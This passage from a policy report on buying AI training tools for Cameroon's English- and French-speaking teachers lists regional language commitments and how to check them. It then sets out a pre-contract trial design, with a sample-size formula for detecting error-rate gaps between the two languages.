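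| Promise or request | Made by | How to check it | Target for languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for AI in local African languages | African Union | List funded projects by language | None |
| Procedures to check AI systems before schools adopt them | African Union | Ask each ministry for its written procedure | None |
| A local language model, "GPT Cameroon" | Cameroon | Test a working version in each language | None in the OECD summary |
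| Terms of use in French and local languages | Francophonie, to platforms | Open each platform's terms and count the languages | "As many as possible" |
| Training of generative AI in French | Francophonie | Ask companies how much French text they use | None |

Terms of use are the easiest to check because anyone with an internet connection can open them, while the amount of French in training data is the hardest because companies seldom publish it. Even if a company fully met either standard, a teacher would still know little about whether a training chatbot suits her class. A minister could make a commitment that citizens can check by promising that, by a certain date, every AI tool the ministry pays for will offer all its lessons in both official languages, and by publishing a list of the tools.

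### Data to collect before choosing a tool

A ministry or charity can collect most of the evidence it needs in a trial lasting a few weeks, before it signs a contract. It should record this evidence separately for English- and French-speaking teachers.

| Test | What to collect | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | How many teachers the programme invited, how many registered and how many finished; which language each reads and writes best | Few French-speaking teachers register, or many stop after the first lesson |
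| Quality | Answers to about 200 real questions from teachers, in English and French | Answers are correct in general but wrong for the class, syllabus or exam |
| Cost | Minutes and megabytes per completed lesson; the supplier's price for the same lessons in each language | The same limit allows fewer questions in French |
| Influence | Which school system the writers and reviewers come from; days taken to correct a reported mistake | Corrections from one group take much longer |

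Teachers from each school system should mark the answers for their own system, without knowing which tool produced them. The number of questions depends on the size of the gap that the buyer wants to find. If the error rates in the two languages are p₁ and p₂, an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% test requires about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

questions in each language. For error rates of 10% and 20%, n is 196. For the gap estimated earlier between Haiku 5.5's answers in English and French (12% against 14%), n is about 4,400. A buyer can therefore leave such small gaps to the companies' own tests and look for the larger ones that come from poor translation or the wrong syllabus. Asking the same questions in both languages usually reduces the number needed.

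Differences between groups of teachers are harder to measure. If 50 teachers in each group take part and about 80% finish, the margin of error for the difference is about 16 percentage points, and it is wider if the teachers come from only a few schools. A small trial can reveal a serious failure, but it can't show that two versions are equally good. Before the trial, the buyer should decide the minimum it requires in each language and how large a gap it will accept, so that the results of a supplier it favours don't influence the standard.

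Teachers who never registered are as important as those who did, because language may have kept them away. The organisers could phone 20 of them, using the official language each prefers, and ask why they did not register. They should list language, data costs, lack of time and lack of interest as possible reasons, to avoid steering answers towards language.

The contract should require the supplier to say which model the tool uses and to give notice before changing it. The buyer can then ask the same 200 questions again, in both languages, before teachers start using the new version. The buyer should keep the questions private so that the supplier can't adjust the tool to them.
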